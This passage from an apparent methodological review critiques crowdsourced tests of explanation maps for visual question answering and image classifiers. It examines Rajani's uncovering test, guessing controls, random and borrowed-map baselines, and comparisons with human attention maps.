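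In the uncovering test, people answer the question from the highlighted part of the image instead of judging the map. The 2017 paper by Rajani and Mooney contains only the comparison test. The uncovering test appeared in 2018, in their book chapter and in Rajani's thesis.

### The three steps

Rajani ranks all the pixels with a non-zero weight in the map. The first image reveals the top third of them, the second the top two thirds, and the last all of them. If a map has 9,000 non-zero pixels, workers see 3,000, 6,000 and then 9,000 pixels of the photograph. Pixels with zero weight stay hidden throughout, including those too faint to pass the threshold when she made the map.

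Workers choose from a short list of answers taken from the multiple-choice version of the VQA dataset. For "What color is the bear?", the options were brown, black, white and "still cannot decide". Workers use the partly visible images to select an answer, then mark the first image that was enough to reach it. The second image is enough with the ensemble map, but even the last is barely enough with the LSTM's map, because it is hard to tell that the object is a bear. Rajani calls the ensemble map more precise, although it highlights a larger part of the photograph.

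If workers look through all three images before they mark one, they already know what the object is. A brown patch in the first image then looks like a bear, and they may mark that image even though they could not have answered from it alone. The figures for the early steps, unlike the figure for the entire map, are therefore partly people's opinions about what would have been enough.

Rajani intends the test to show whether a person can reach the same prediction as the model, but counts a trial as a success when the worker picks the correct answer. These are the same only if the model is right. Rajani left out the items for which most workers thought the ensemble's answer was wrong, so the difference may be small in practice. Still, a map that shows exactly why a model made a mistake gets no credit. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, advise against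 using correct answers supplied by people to evaluate faithfulness, because a model's wrong predictions should be interpretable as well as its right ones.

### How often workers could answer

As in the comparison test, Rajani used 200 image-question pairs for each way of merging the maps and took the majority choice of three workers. The table gives the percentage of cases in which they felt able to answer and chose the correct answer:

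| Map | Top third | Top two thirds | Entire map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalized weighted average | 29% | 35% | 69% |
| Weighted average | 17% | 28% | 64% |
| LSTM | 10% | 22% | 42% |
| HieCoAtt | 9% | 19% | 38% |
| MCB | 11% | 20% | 46% |

The percentages are cumulative, so the 35% includes the 29% who needed only the top third. Agreement among the workers was 79%, versus 88% in the comparison test.

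The abstract of *Ensembling Visual Explanations* reports that the ensemble map is sufficient for people to answer the question at least 64% of the time. That figure is for the weighted-average ensemble when the entire map is used, and it falls to 17% when only the top third is used. Rajani's thesis defense slides present the 64% as a comparison with the single models' maps, but it measures how often people could answer using the ensemble map, not how often that map did better than the others.

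The last step, which reveals the lowest-weighted third of the map, helped people most. It raised the penalized version's result by 34 points, compared with 6 for the middle third. For all five kinds of map, about half of the final result comes from this step. If the weights ranked pixels by how useful they are to people, most of the gain should come at the start. One likely reason it doesn't is that people need an outline or some surroundings to make sense of the highest-weighted patch. For example, a patch of brown fur shows an animal's color but not that the animal is a bear.

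Rajani also breaks the results down by the number of models that gave the same answer as the ensemble. These are the percentages for the entire map:

| Models that agreed with the ensemble | Penalized | Weighted average | LSTM | HieCoAtt | MCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | not applicable | 64% | 37% | 31% | 44% |
| Two | 69% | 67% | 46% | 45% | 48% |
| One | 70% | 60% | 41% | 39% | 48% |

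The thesis's text and table differ on the bottom row. The text gives 70% for the weighted average and 60% for the penalized version, while the table reverses them, as here. The table is probably right, because the penalized version's overall figure of 69% cannot be an average of 69% and 60%.

In that row, the weighted average includes maps that the two dissenting models were forced to produce for the ensemble's answer. Rajani says she left these forced maps out of the main results, but they seem to be included. The weighted average's overall result for the top third is 17%, lower than its 18% with three agreeing models and its 20% with two. Only the forced maps, at 12%, could have brought the overall result below both.

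Workers could not decide without the whole photograph for 14% of the questions with the penalized maps and 17% with the weighted average. For the single models, the shares were 43% for LSTM, 51% for HieCoAtt and 42% for MCB. The thesis gives the same three shares for the questions on which all the models agreed. For HieCoAtt and MCB, these shares are higher than in either of the other groups of questions, so they are probably not true averages over all the questions.

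The undecided shares within each group are more useful, because they make it possible to calculate how often workers were right when they did answer. When one model agreed with the ensemble, workers using the penalized maps could not decide on 10% of the questions and answered 70% correctly, so they were right on 78% of the questions they answered. The figure is 79% for the weighted average, 76% for LSTM and HieCoAtt, and 77% for MCB. In this group, then, the maps differ in how often people felt able to answer, but hardly in how often their answers were right. Accuracy on answered questions varies more when two models agreed, from 73% to 84%, and most when all three did, from 63% for HieCoAtt to 77% for the weighted average.

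### How sure the differences are

In Rajani's tests, the penalized maps were significantly better than those of all three single models. The weighted average showed only a trend towards significance against each single model, and neither merging method was significantly better than the other.

That trend is weaker than one would expect from the percentages. If two kinds of map succeed on shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of $n$ independent items each, an approximate test statistic is

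$$z = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{\sqrt{\dfrac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \dfrac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}}.$$

With 200 items, the weighted average's 64% and MCB's 46% give a $z$ of about 3.7, well above the 1.96 needed for significance. Sixty items would be just enough. For the comparison test, Rajani mentions t-tests "across several batches", and she may have done the same here. If each batch counted as one observation, the sample was small and the test could easily miss an 18-point gap. In that case, a non-significant result is weak evidence that two maps are equally good.

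### Large maps reveal more of the picture

How much of the photograph each step reveals depends on how many non-zero pixels the map has. If they cover 60% of the image, the three steps reveal 20%, 40% and 60% of it. If they cover 15%, the steps reveal 5%, 10% and 15%, so the smaller map reveals less at the last step than the larger one does at the first. A map that gives every pixel some positive weight reveals the whole photograph at the last step, so it would do very well there without singling out any part of the image.

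This could explain why people more often felt able to answer with the ensemble maps. The ensemble map for the bear question was larger than the LSTM's, but Rajani's tables do not give the average area for each kind of map, so we cannot tell how often this happened. A lower threshold also enlarges a map by keeping more pixels, which can only help it at the last step of this test.

Rajani points out the problem and offers a normalized version of the test. It reveals a quarter, half and then three quarters of the whole image, again starting with the highest-weighted pixels. When a map runs out of non-zero pixels, randomly chosen pixels from the rest of the image make up the difference, and the image looks as if it were covered in snow. For the two maps just described, workers would see the following:

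| | A quarter of the image | Half | Three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map covering 60% | The top 42% of the map | The top 83% of the map | The entire map and 38% of the other pixels |
| Map covering 15% | The entire map and 12% of the other pixels | The entire map and 41% of the other pixels | The entire map and 71% of the other pixels |

These are the results of the normalized version:

| Map | A quarter of the image | Half | Three quarters |
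|---|---|---|---|
| Penalized weighted average | 23% | 38% | 76% |
| Weighted average | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| LSTM | 10% | 24% | 65% |
| HieCoAtt | 10% | 23% | 57% |
| MCB | 12% | 25% | 64% |

At the last step, the penalized version leads MCB by 12 points, compared with 23 in the original test. Its advantage over the single models is no longer significant, only a trend. The weighted average shows a trend against HieCoAtt alone.

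These results don't show that area accounted for half of the original lead. The last step of the original test reveals only the map, while the last step of the normalized version reveals three quarters of the photograph, whatever the map looks like. With that much visible, people can answer many questions even if the map is poor, which by itself brings all the scores closer together. With the whole photograph visible, the scores would be equal. The earlier steps don't match either, since a third of a map can cover more or less than a quarter of an image.

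The normalized results show that area alone does not explain the ensemble maps' success. With equal areas visible, the penalized version leads MCB by 11, 13 and 12 points at the three steps. At the first step, it reveals enough for people to answer nearly twice as many questions as MCB does.

The 12-point lead is uncertain. In the breakdown of the normalized results, MCB's last-step figures are 51%, 67% and 63% for three, two and one agreeing models. Their plain average is about 60%, not 64%, which would make the lead 16 points. (The 67% comes from the table. The text has 63% and again swaps the results of the two merging methods.) Between the original test and the normalized one, the penalized version's last-step lead over MCB fell from 21 points to 11 when two models agreed, and from 22 to 10 when only one did. But when all three agreed, the weighted average led MCB by 20 points in both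 tests.

The normalized version also doesn't treat large and small maps quite equally. Halfway through, a large map is still revealing a connected region in the order of its own ranking, while a small map has revealed its entire region and is surrounded by random pixels. Whether this helps or hurts the small map depends on how much people can make out from random pixels.

### Starting from a nearly blank image

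Lu, Tolmachev and colleagues (2021), in *Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods*, ran a similar test of image classification that included a random ordering of the pixels. They adapted Peekaboom, an online game in which one player reveals small areas of a picture and the other guesses what it shows, by replacing the first player with an explanation map. Workers first see 5% of the image and choose between the correct label, several wrong ones and "I don't know". If they answer wrongly or don't know, they see more. They must answer at each step before seeing the next, so hindsight does not affect the early results.

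About 3,200 workers took part, with ten judging each combination of image and map. There were 300 photographs of food and 950 of animals, and all the maps explained the same ResNet50 network. Lu and colleagues plotted the share of correct answers $a_i$ against the share of the image revealed, $r_i$, and computed the area under the curve:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \sum_{i=2}^{n} \tfrac{1}{2}\,(r_i - r_{i-1})(a_i + a_{i-1}).$$

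A high value means that people could answer early. The researchers also gave the task to the network. In one test it received only the highest-ranked pixels, as people did, and in another they removed those pixels from the image. A low value is good in the removal test, since it means that the network's accuracy fell quickly. These are the results for the food photographs:

| Source of the ordering | People, pixels revealed | Network, pixels kept | Network, pixels removed (lower is better) |
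|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.639 | 0.669 | 0.159 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.469 | 0.340 | 0.060 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.425 | 0.265 | 0.072 |
| Plain gradient | 0.396 | 0.316 | 0.087 |
| Random | 0.334 | 0.136 | 0.140 |

The plain gradient measures how strongly each pixel affects the score, and SmoothGrad averages that gradient over several noisy copies of the image. Grad-CAM's pixels were the most helpful to both people and the network when they had to answer from those pixels alone. In the removal test, however, Grad-CAM did worse than a random ordering. At least by these tests, the map that best identifies sufficient pixels can be the worst at identifying necessary ones. Grad-CAM also came first with people on the animal photographs, scoring 0.752.

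Lu and colleagues think Grad-CAM did well with people because its maps consist of connected regions. People can see part of an object in a patch of a photograph, but very little in the same number of scattered pixels. A patch chosen without using the network would have the same advantage, so a random patch of the same size would be a better baseline for Grad-CAM than random pixels.

The low scores for random pixels suggest that the snow in Rajani's normalized test is usually a poor substitute for a connected region. If so, large maps kept part of their advantage in that test. Snow may still help considerably at the last step, where a small map leaves more than two thirds of the remaining pixels visible.

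Lu and colleagues treat the workers' results as the ground truth and rate the automated tests by how closely they match those results. This suits their goal of learning which maps people can interpret. Someone who wants to know which map is faithful to the network would have no reason to use people's success as the standard.

### From the person's answer to the model's evidence

It is natural to think that if a person can answer from the region a model highlighted, the model probably used that region. That conclusion depends on several premises:

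1. A person who sees only the highlighted region gives the same answer as the model.
2. The person got the answer from the region and not from the question or the list of options.
3. If a region is sufficient for a person, it is also sufficient for the model.
4. If a region is sufficient for the model, the model used it when it had the whole image.

The uncovering test measures the first of these if the model's answer is correct. Measuring the second requires a control for guessing, which Rajani's design doesn't have. The test doesn't measure the other two, which are about the model, because the model isn't used after it supplies the map.

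People and models may not be able to answer from the same regions, since even two similar networks may not. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for the smallest parts of an image that are enough for a classifier to label it. They repeatedly masked the pixel whose loss least reduced the network's confidence, until only 5% of the pixels remained. One network classified 94.8% of the images correctly from the remaining pixels. A second network with the same architecture and training data, but a different random start, classified only 25.8% correctly from those pixels.

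When the language prior alone determines a model's answer, every region of the image is sufficient for that answer, so a region's sufficiency doesn't show that the model used it. For example, a model might answer "brown" to every question about the color of a bear.

An object detector's map contains no information about the VQA model, yet it can pass an uncovering test, just as it could win a comparison test. Suppose the "brown" model receives a photograph of a brown bear, and the detector draws a box around the bear that covers 12% of the image, with the highest weights in the middle. People who see the box can easily tell that the animal is a brown bear, so the box does very well in the original test. In the normalized version, the entire box is visible at the first step. But the VQA model would have answered "brown" even if the bear had been white.

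A map can faithfully show a model's shortcut and still fail this test. For the earlier model that answers "cow" whenever an image contains grass, a faithful map uncovers only the field, so people can't tell whether the animal is a cow, a horse or a sheep. A map that wrongly highlighted the cow would pass because it would let people see the animal.

The faithful map might even pass the normalized version of the test for the wrong reason. Suppose the grass covers 60% of the photograph, the cow 15% and the sky 25%. At the last step, people see all the grass and a random 38% or so of the remaining pixels, including about 38% of the cow. If they recognize the cow, the map gets credit for pixels to which it gave no weight.

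Real models also rely on evidence that is useless to people. Carter and colleagues mention a skin cancer classifier that relied on rulers in the photographs, because dermatologists tend to place a ruler beside a spot they already suspect. A faithful map would highlight the ruler, which people could not use to diagnose cancer. In their own experiments, classifiers for the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset were on average slightly more confident when given 5% of the pixels than when given the complete image. According to Carter and colleagues, people cannot make out anything meaningful in those pixels. Maps that highlighted them would correctly show what is sufficient for the network but would fail an uncovering test with people. This result does not establish whether the network relies mainly on the same pixels when it has the complete image.

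People can succeed at an uncovering test for reasons unconnected with the model, so measuring what they can do does not avoid the weakness of asking for their opinions. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a similar problem with a different kind of test, in which people use a model's explanations to do a task better. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would soon learn to trust the model when the explanation looked sensible, and their decisions would improve, although the highlighted words had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

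An experiment in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) shows how much the evidence that helps people answer can differ from the evidence a network used. It used photographs with captions in them and networks that relied much more on the picture than on the caption. Fifty crowd workers looked at saliency maps and judged whether the picture or the caption had mattered more to the network. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. For a network trained with accurate captions, they thought the caption had mattered more. In an uncovering test, a map that highlighted an accurate caption would do very well because people could read the answer, even though the network had relied mostly on the picture.

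Near the end of her thesis, Rajani similarly concludes that her own test arguably measures only whether an explanation is plausible or relevant.

Experimenters can test whether people and models can answer from the same regions by giving both the same parts of an image. Müller and colleagues did this for image classification with a ResNet. They used regions selected by Grad-CAM and by XRAI, another method that highlights connected regions, as well as regions taken from people's eye movements or marked by hand. Human and network performance largely agreed on the Grad-CAM and XRAI regions. Both found Grad-CAM's regions easy to classify when the photograph showed a room or a landscape but not when it showed an object, and XRAI's regions had the opposite pattern. On the regions that came from people, human and network performance diverged. How well a person's success predicts the network's therefore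 depends on how the region was chosen.

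## What people can answer without the highlighted evidence

A worker in an uncovering test can answer correctly without using the highlighted content, by guessing from the question, recognizing an object from the outline of the revealed patch, or making out the scene from stray pixels. These answers still count in the map's favor. To measure how much of a score depends on the highlighted content, an experimenter has to run the test again without that content and count the correct answers that remain.

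### Guessing from the question

Agrawal and colleagues had people answer VQA questions from the question alone, from the question and a one-sentence caption of the photograph, and from the question and the photograph itself. People wrote their own answers. These are the percentages they got right:

| What people had | All questions | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 40.81 | 67.60 | 25.77 | 21.22 |
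| Question and caption | 57.47 | 78.97 | 39.68 | 44.41 |
| Question and image | 83.30 | 95.77 | 83.39 | 72.67 |

The caption row comes from a separate set of 3,000 questions, so its distance from the other rows is approximate.

People without the photograph got about half as many questions right as people who had it. Yes/no questions make up 38% of the dataset but nearly two thirds of the questions people answered correctly without the photograph. On questions that begin "what color", people scored 28.71% without the photograph and 86.06% with it. On questions that begin "is there", they scored 72.48% without it and 96.43% with it. A score of 69% in an uncovering test would therefore be impressive for color questions but nearly worthless for yes/no questions. Rajani drew her items at random from the test questions, and her tables do not separate the question types.

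People are also worse at guessing than models that have learned the dataset's statistics. "Tennis" is by far the most common answer to "what sport" questions, but people who saw only the question got 17.86% of them right, while a model that also saw only the question got 37.96%. Over all questions, Agrawal and colleagues' best question-only model reached 50.39%. On yes/no questions, people did slightly worse than a program that always answers "yes", which scores 70.81%.

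Other datasets show the same gap. In *Visual7W* (2015), which has no yes/no questions, five workers chose among four written answers without seeing the image. Their majority choice was right 35.3% of the time, against 25% by chance, and a question-only model reached 46.2%. With the image, people reached 96.6%. *Ask Your Neurons* (2016) reports that its best question-only model scored more than nine points higher on DAQUAR, an earlier VQA dataset, than people who had not seen the images.

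A model's question-only accuracy would therefore overstate how much of an uncovering score comes from people's guesses. The control has to use people who see the question and the options but none of the image. They should answer about as many questions as the workers in the main test, since people who answer dozens may notice that "yes" and "2" are often right.

### What a list of options adds

A list of options can supply an answer that people wouldn't have thought of themselves. In the study by Agrawal and colleagues, people who could see the image scored 80.62% when they wrote their own answers and 88.53% when they chose from a list. The paper doesn't report both scores for people who couldn't see the image. Its question-only model scored about five points higher with the list overall, and eleven points higher on questions whose answer wasn't a number, "yes" or "no".

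Those lists had 18 options and offered some protection against guessing. Besides the correct answer and the ten most popular answers in the dataset, each list included wrong answers from people who had tried to answer the question without seeing the image. A person inclined to guess "red" would usually find it on the list, whether or not it was right.

Rajani shortened these lists but doesn't explain in her text how she did it. For the question about the bear, she kept three colors. A random guess is right 6% of the time with 18 options and 33% of the time with three.

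She also counted the majority choice of three workers, which changes the effect of guessing. If each worker picks one of three colors at random, at least two of them pick the right one with probability

$$3\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right) + \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^3 = \tfrac{7}{27} \approx 26\%.$$

But suppose the bear is brown and each worker has a 60% chance of guessing that, because most people expect bears to be brown. The majority is then right 65% of the time. Voting reduces the effect of lucky random guesses but increases the effect of shared expectations that happen to be true.

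### What the mask gives away

An uncovering test hides part of the photograph, but the outline of the visible part also gives people information. If a map closely follows the body of a giraffe, people will see a giraffe-shaped window and can name the animal even if the pixels inside are too dark to make out.

Lu and colleagues found results consistent with this when they revealed photographs of food and animals in the order given by different maps. Guided Backpropagation mostly marks the edges of objects, so its highest-ranked pixels trace an outline. It scored 0.696 on the animals, not far behind Grad-CAM's 0.752, but only 0.469 on the food, against Grad-CAM's 0.639. Animals have more distinctive outlines than plates of food. The animal photographs don't seem to have been much easier in general, since a random ordering scored about the same on both sets (0.354 for animals and 0.334 for food).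 However, the edge pixels also show some fur and color, so this comparison can't separate their effect from that of the outline. A direct control would paint the revealed area a uniform gray without changing its shape. If people still did better than with no pixels, the outline would be helping them.

Grad-CAM maps are too coarse to trace legs and ears, so outlines probably helped Rajani's workers less than they would with a finer map. The random pixels in her normalized test are a more serious concern. Neighboring pixels usually have similar colors, so a few of them are enough to estimate the color of a small area. If the brightness within a block of 10 by 10 pixels has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average of 12 randomly chosen pixels is typically off by about $\sigma/\sqrt{12}$, or $0.29\sigma$. In principle, 12% of the pixels are therefore enough to reconstruct a small, blurred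 copy of the whole photograph, which can be enough to tell a beach from a kitchen. Knowing the general scene helps with VQA, since people who had only a caption did much better than people who had only the question.

In practice, people extract less than this from scattered pixels. One minus the score of Lu and colleagues is roughly the average share of the image visible at the first correct answer, assuming that workers who have answered correctly count as correct from then on and that all workers answer correctly by the end. This gives 67% on food and 65% on animals for random pixels, compared with 36% and 25% for Grad-CAM.

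The last step of Rajani's normalized test reveals 75% of the image. If her photographs were similarly hard to recognize, many workers could have answered at that step from random pixels. The control is a random map of equal area, made by ranking the pixels at random and revealing the same number. For maps that highlight connected regions, the experimenter should also test a connected patch in a random place.

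Photographers tend to put their subject near the middle, so a map that always reveals the middle of the picture will often uncover the subject, even though the map does not depend on the image, the question or the model. A useful explanation map should do better than this centre-weighted map.

A stricter control is to apply the model's map for one photograph to a different photograph. This keeps the area, smoothness and typical position of a real map but removes its connection to the picture. If people do as well with the mismatched map as with the photograph's own, they are not benefiting from the specific regions the model highlights in that photograph.

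### Seeing the steps in order

Each step of an uncovering test shows everything from the step before, so remembering earlier steps gives a worker no extra pixels. But the worker has had more time to think and may have ruled out some answers. In the study by Lu and colleagues, more of the image is revealed after a wrong answer, so the worker learns that the answer was wrong. With five options, a worker who sees nothing useful and never repeats a guess has a 20% chance of having found the answer after one step, 40% after two and 60% after three. A first impression can also mislead a worker, who may mistake a brown patch for a dog and keep seeing a dog in later steps.

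Rajani's workers didn't learn whether they were right, so they couldn't eliminate options in this way. But a worker who had guessed "brown" still had to mark one of the three images as sufficient, and the last would be the natural choice. Such guesses may have contributed to the large jump in scores at the last step.

To measure these effects, experimenters can show each worker only one step of each item and compare the results with those of workers who see the whole sequence. A test with three steps then needs three times as many judgments. Workers also shouldn't see the same photograph again with a different map.

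### Taking the guesses out of a score

Rajani's thesis reports no control condition without pixels, none with a random, centre-weighted or borrowed map, and none in which workers saw only one step. Her normalized test equalizes the visible area but does not measure how many questions people would have answered correctly with a useless map.

The workers scored 69% with the penalized maps. If they would have answered 40% of the questions correctly with no pixels visible (an invented figure), the maps account for at most 29 points. Part of that gain may come from the outline or from the extra context that any patch of that size would show. If they had scored 55% with a random patch of equal area (also an invented figure), the choice of region would account for only 14 points.

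The control result is also an estimate, so it needs a reasonably large sample. With 200 independent questions in each condition, the 29-point difference has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points either way.

One can also ask how often the revealed area was sufficient for people, whether or not they could have guessed the answer. Let $s$ be the score with the map, $g$ the score without pixels and $k$ the share of questions for which the revealed area is sufficient. If the map is sufficient equally often for questions that people can guess and for questions that they can't, then

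$$s = k + (1-k)\,g, \qquad k = \frac{s-g}{1-g}.$$

With $s = 0.69$ and $g = 0.40$, $k$ is 0.48, so the revealed area is sufficient for 48% of the questions. People's score rises by only 29 points because they would have guessed the answers to some of those questions anyway.

The same formula lowers the score for MCB's maps from 46% to 10%. The penalized maps' lead over MCB's grows from 23 points to 38, because guessing adds more to the weaker map's score. So ordinary guessing is unlikely to explain why the ensemble maps scored higher. It is more of a problem for the claim that these maps were sufficient for people 64% or 69% of the time.

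The assumed 40% is close to the 40.81% that Agrawal and colleagues measured, but the task in their question-only condition was to guess. Rajani's workers could choose "cannot decide", which never counts as correct. If 75 of 100 workers who see no pixels choose that option and 15 of the other 25 guess correctly, the score is 15%, and 54 points of the same 69% would be attributable to the map. The control must therefore offer the same options and instructions as the main test.

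Rajani's own results suggest that the true rate was somewhat below 40%. Workers who saw HieCoAtt's maps got the same questions and could guess just as freely, yet they scored only 38%, and 31% when all three models agreed with the ensemble. People who saw no pixels could score higher than that only if the maps misled workers or made them less willing to guess.

The "cannot decide" option also makes the score depend on workers' confidence. A worker who sees a brown smear might guess "brown" even if the smear adds little to what the question already suggests. The number of workers who answered is therefore worth reporting along with how many of them were right.

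Guessing matters just as much when experimenters hide the evidence instead of showing it. Müller and colleagues describe this reversed test, which removes the areas with the highest weights and keeps the rest of the picture. If people needed those areas, they should do worse, but their score is unlikely to fall much below what they can get from the question alone. People get 83% of the questions right with the whole photograph and 41% with no photograph, so the photograph adds 42 points. If they got 50% right without the highlighted regions, they would keep only 9 of those 42 points, even though 50% is more than half of 83%.

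People may still be able to answer some questions from the shape of the hidden area. If a map covers a cow exactly, hiding the highlighted area leaves a cow-shaped hole in the field.

### Guessing games with better controls

The study by Lu and colleagues had a random baseline, made workers commit themselves at each step, and was large enough to show how many judgments such a test needs. On food, Grad-CAM scored 0.639 with ten workers for each combination of photograph and map, and 0.610 with one. The methods ranked in the same order with one worker as with ten, on both food and animals. Some of those judgments could instead have come from a group that saw only one step per item.

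Workers could still answer correctly by guessing. The wrong labels were random, so a worker who could make out only a creamy white patch might pick "ice cream" because the alternatives were steak and salad. There was no penalty for a wrong guess, and workers finished the item sooner if they guessed right. Workers started with 5% of the image visible, so the study did not measure how well they could answer with none of it visible.

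Each worker judged 20 randomly chosen combinations. Unless the software prevented repeats, about 40% of the workers on the food photographs would have seen a photograph twice, with different maps. These repeats would affect only about one judgment in 40.

Morrison, Jain and colleagues (2023) argue in *Eye into AI* that a single random baseline is not enough, because people may succeed because of how a method presents the image, not because it picks the right parts. Their game had a separate baseline for each method and used 39 photographs, each of one clear object that the network GoogLeNet had classified correctly. Fifty players first saw a tenth of the photograph's pixels, then another tenth every ten seconds until four tenths were visible. They typed their guesses instead of choosing from a list, and earned more points for earlier correct answers.

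Grad-CAM's baseline was the map from another photograph, so a parrot might be revealed using the map for a bell pepper. From the first tenth of the image, 54% of players named the object with the photograph's own map and 8% with another photograph's. LIME highlights patches of similar pixels, and its baseline was a random choice of such patches. At the same step, 36% named the object from LIME's patches and 6% from random ones. Across all four steps, both methods were still significantly better than their baselines, though less clearly.

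The game also comes close to testing pure guessing. In some rounds, players saw no part of the photograph, only abstract images generated to show what individual units in the network respond to. When those units were chosen at random, one player in 50 guessed the object. Having players type their answers therefore seems to have kept lucky guesses to around 2%, although the odd images may have discouraged some people. Players got a hint about the category and then a list of four options, for fewer points, only if they were still stuck after all four steps.

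However, rewarding early answers can encourage guessing. *Deep Reveal*, a game described in *Interpretable Network Visualizations* (2024), also gives players fewer points the more of the image they reveal. Its main purpose is to collect descriptions of the features that helped players, so an early lucky guess matters less there than in a comparison of maps. A test of sufficiency would be better if it penalized a wrong answer more than "cannot decide".

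The borrowed map is the most informative of these baselines because it rules out most other explanations. Area, smoothness, a preference for the middle and lucky guesses should help about as much with the wrong map as with the right one. The remaining 46 points for Grad-CAM must therefore come mostly from how the map fits the particular photograph, including any help from the object's outline. An object detector's map would also fit the photograph, so it would beat this baseline too.

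## Comparing a model's map with where people look

Experimenters can also ask people to make their own maps and measure how well a model's map matches them. Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, collected such maps with a deblurring game. A crowd worker sees a question and a blurred photograph, and drags the mouse to sharpen the parts needed to answer the question. Going over a spot again sharpens it further. The strokes become a human attention map, which depends on the question as well as the photograph. In one scene, people sharpened the player and the racket for "Which game is being played?" and the floor for "What type is the surface?"

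### Three versions of the game

In the simplest version, workers sharpened the image until they could answer, then typed their answer. They often stopped too early. A worker asked how many players were visible might find two, answer "2" and never sharpen the corner with the third. In another version, workers also saw the correct answer and had to sharpen only as much as someone else would need to answer. In the last version, they saw the answer and the original photograph.

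Das and colleagues chose among the versions by showing the sharpened images to other people and asking them the questions. This was an uncovering test of regions chosen by people, and it came two years before Rajani's test of regions chosen by models.

| What the person sharpening the image saw | Accuracy of the people who then answered |
|---|---|
| Question and blurred image | 75.2% |
| Question, blurred image and correct answer | 78.7% |
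| Question, blurred image, correct answer and original photograph | 71.2% |
| No sharpening: people answered from the original photograph | 80.0% |

The people with the most information chose the least helpful regions. They had to imagine what someone who hadn't seen the photograph would need, a task Das and colleagues call counter-intuitive.

The 78.7% score is only 1.3 points below the score with the original photograph, but it doesn't measure how much the sharpened regions contributed. The rest of the photograph was still visible but blurred, and the comparison doesn't include a score for a blurred photograph with no sharpened regions.

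For the VQA-HAT dataset, about 800 workers made maps for 58,475 training questions and 1,374 validation questions. The dataset uses the version in which workers saw the correct answer, so the maps show what they thought someone else would need to see. This is not quite the same as where people look when trying to find the answer.

### Two ways to score a match

Das and colleagues shrink each map to 14 by 14 cells and compute the rank correlation between the model's map and the human one. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of cell $i$ and there are $n$ cells without ties, the rank correlation is

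$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Another common measure is the earth mover's distance. It treats each map as a pile of earth with a total weight of 1 and asks how much work it takes to turn one pile into the other. If $f_{ij}$ is the weight moved from cell $i$ to cell $j$ and $c_{ij}$ is the distance between those cells, then

$$\mathrm{EMD} = \min_{f \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}\,c_{ij},$$

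where the weight leaving each cell must equal its weight in one map and the weight arriving must equal its weight in the other. Low values mean a close match.

The two measures can disagree. In this invented example, a photograph consists of four cells in a row, one unit apart:

| | Hydrant | Pavement | Road | Car | Rank correlation with people | Earth mover's distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
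| People | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 | | |
| Map P | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Map Q | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.10 |
| Map R | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 1.0 | 0.75 |

Map P ranks the pavement above the hydrant, so two ranks are off by one and the correlation is 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × 15) = 0.8. Map Q swaps only the two least important cells but has the same correlation. P is four times as far from the human map as Q by earth mover's distance, because 0.4 of the weight has to move one cell for P and only 0.1 for Q. Map R is almost flat, so it hardly singles out the hydrant, but it ranks the cells in the same order as the human map. Das and colleagues chose rank correlation because it ignores how peaked a map is, since a simple setting can make attention weights sharper or flatter without changing their order.

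With 196 cells, much of a rank correlation comes from the order of unimportant cells. Cells that a person never sharpened are tied, and Das and colleagues break ties by adding tiny random numbers, which lowers the highest expected score for a model's map. If a share $u$ of the cells is tied at the bottom and the model's map gets everything else right, the expected correlation is roughly $1-u^3$, or 0.49 when people leave 80% of the cells untouched. Agreement between people is therefore a fairer benchmark for a model's score than 1.

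### The best match came from a map that ignored the question

Das and colleagues tested the attention maps of two VQA models, SAN and HieCoAtt. SAN has two attention layers. HieCoAtt, one of the three models in Rajani's ensemble, has separate maps for the words, the phrases and the whole question. For comparison, they included a saliency model by Judd and colleagues, which doesn't receive the question and predicts where people look when they view a picture freely for three seconds.

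| Map | Correlation with human maps | Correlation after removing human maps that favor the centre |
|---|---|---|
| SAN | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| HieCoAtt, words | 0.246 | 0.062 |
| HieCoAtt, phrases | 0.256 | 0.048 |
| HieCoAtt, whole question | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| Judd saliency | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| Fixed map of the centre | 0.458 | |
| Another person | 0.623 | |

The saliency model and a fixed bright spot in the middle of the picture each matched where people looked nearly twice as well as either VQA model did. The fixed spot did well because people often ask about whatever is in the middle and therefore sharpen it.

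To control for this, Das and colleagues removed every human map that correlated positively with the centre map. Saliency then did worse than all the VQA maps. However, the remaining human maps avoid the centre, so any map that favors the centre is bound to do badly on them. The standard errors roughly double or triple, which suggests that only a small part of the 1,374 questions remained. HieCoAtt's correlation of 0.114 on that part is weak, but it is evidence that its maps respond to something besides the centre.

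The paper concludes that VQA models of the time did not seem to attend to the same regions as people. It also observes that the more accurate model matched people slightly better, but this is based on two models and a difference of 0.015, and HieCoAtt's word map scored slightly below SAN's.

Even the main conclusion is about attention maps, which may not show which image regions the models used. *Taking a HINT*, a later paper by Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, measured how much the answer's score changed in a different VQA model when each object was hidden in turn. These changes had a rank correlation of only 0.10 with the model's attention weights, compared with 0.48 for gradients. If the maps in the 2016 study were similarly unfaithful, the models could have relied on the same regions as people without their attention maps showing it.

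A poor match doesn't mean the model used bad evidence, either. A model might recognize tennis from the lines on the court while people sharpen the racket. Either region could be sufficient to answer the question, and Das and colleagues point out that, for people, any region containing a sufficient one is also sufficient.

A good match between a model's map and where people look does not show that the model uses those regions. The saliency model's maps, like an object detector's map, contain no information about any VQA model, yet they matched where people looked better than the VQA models' own maps did.

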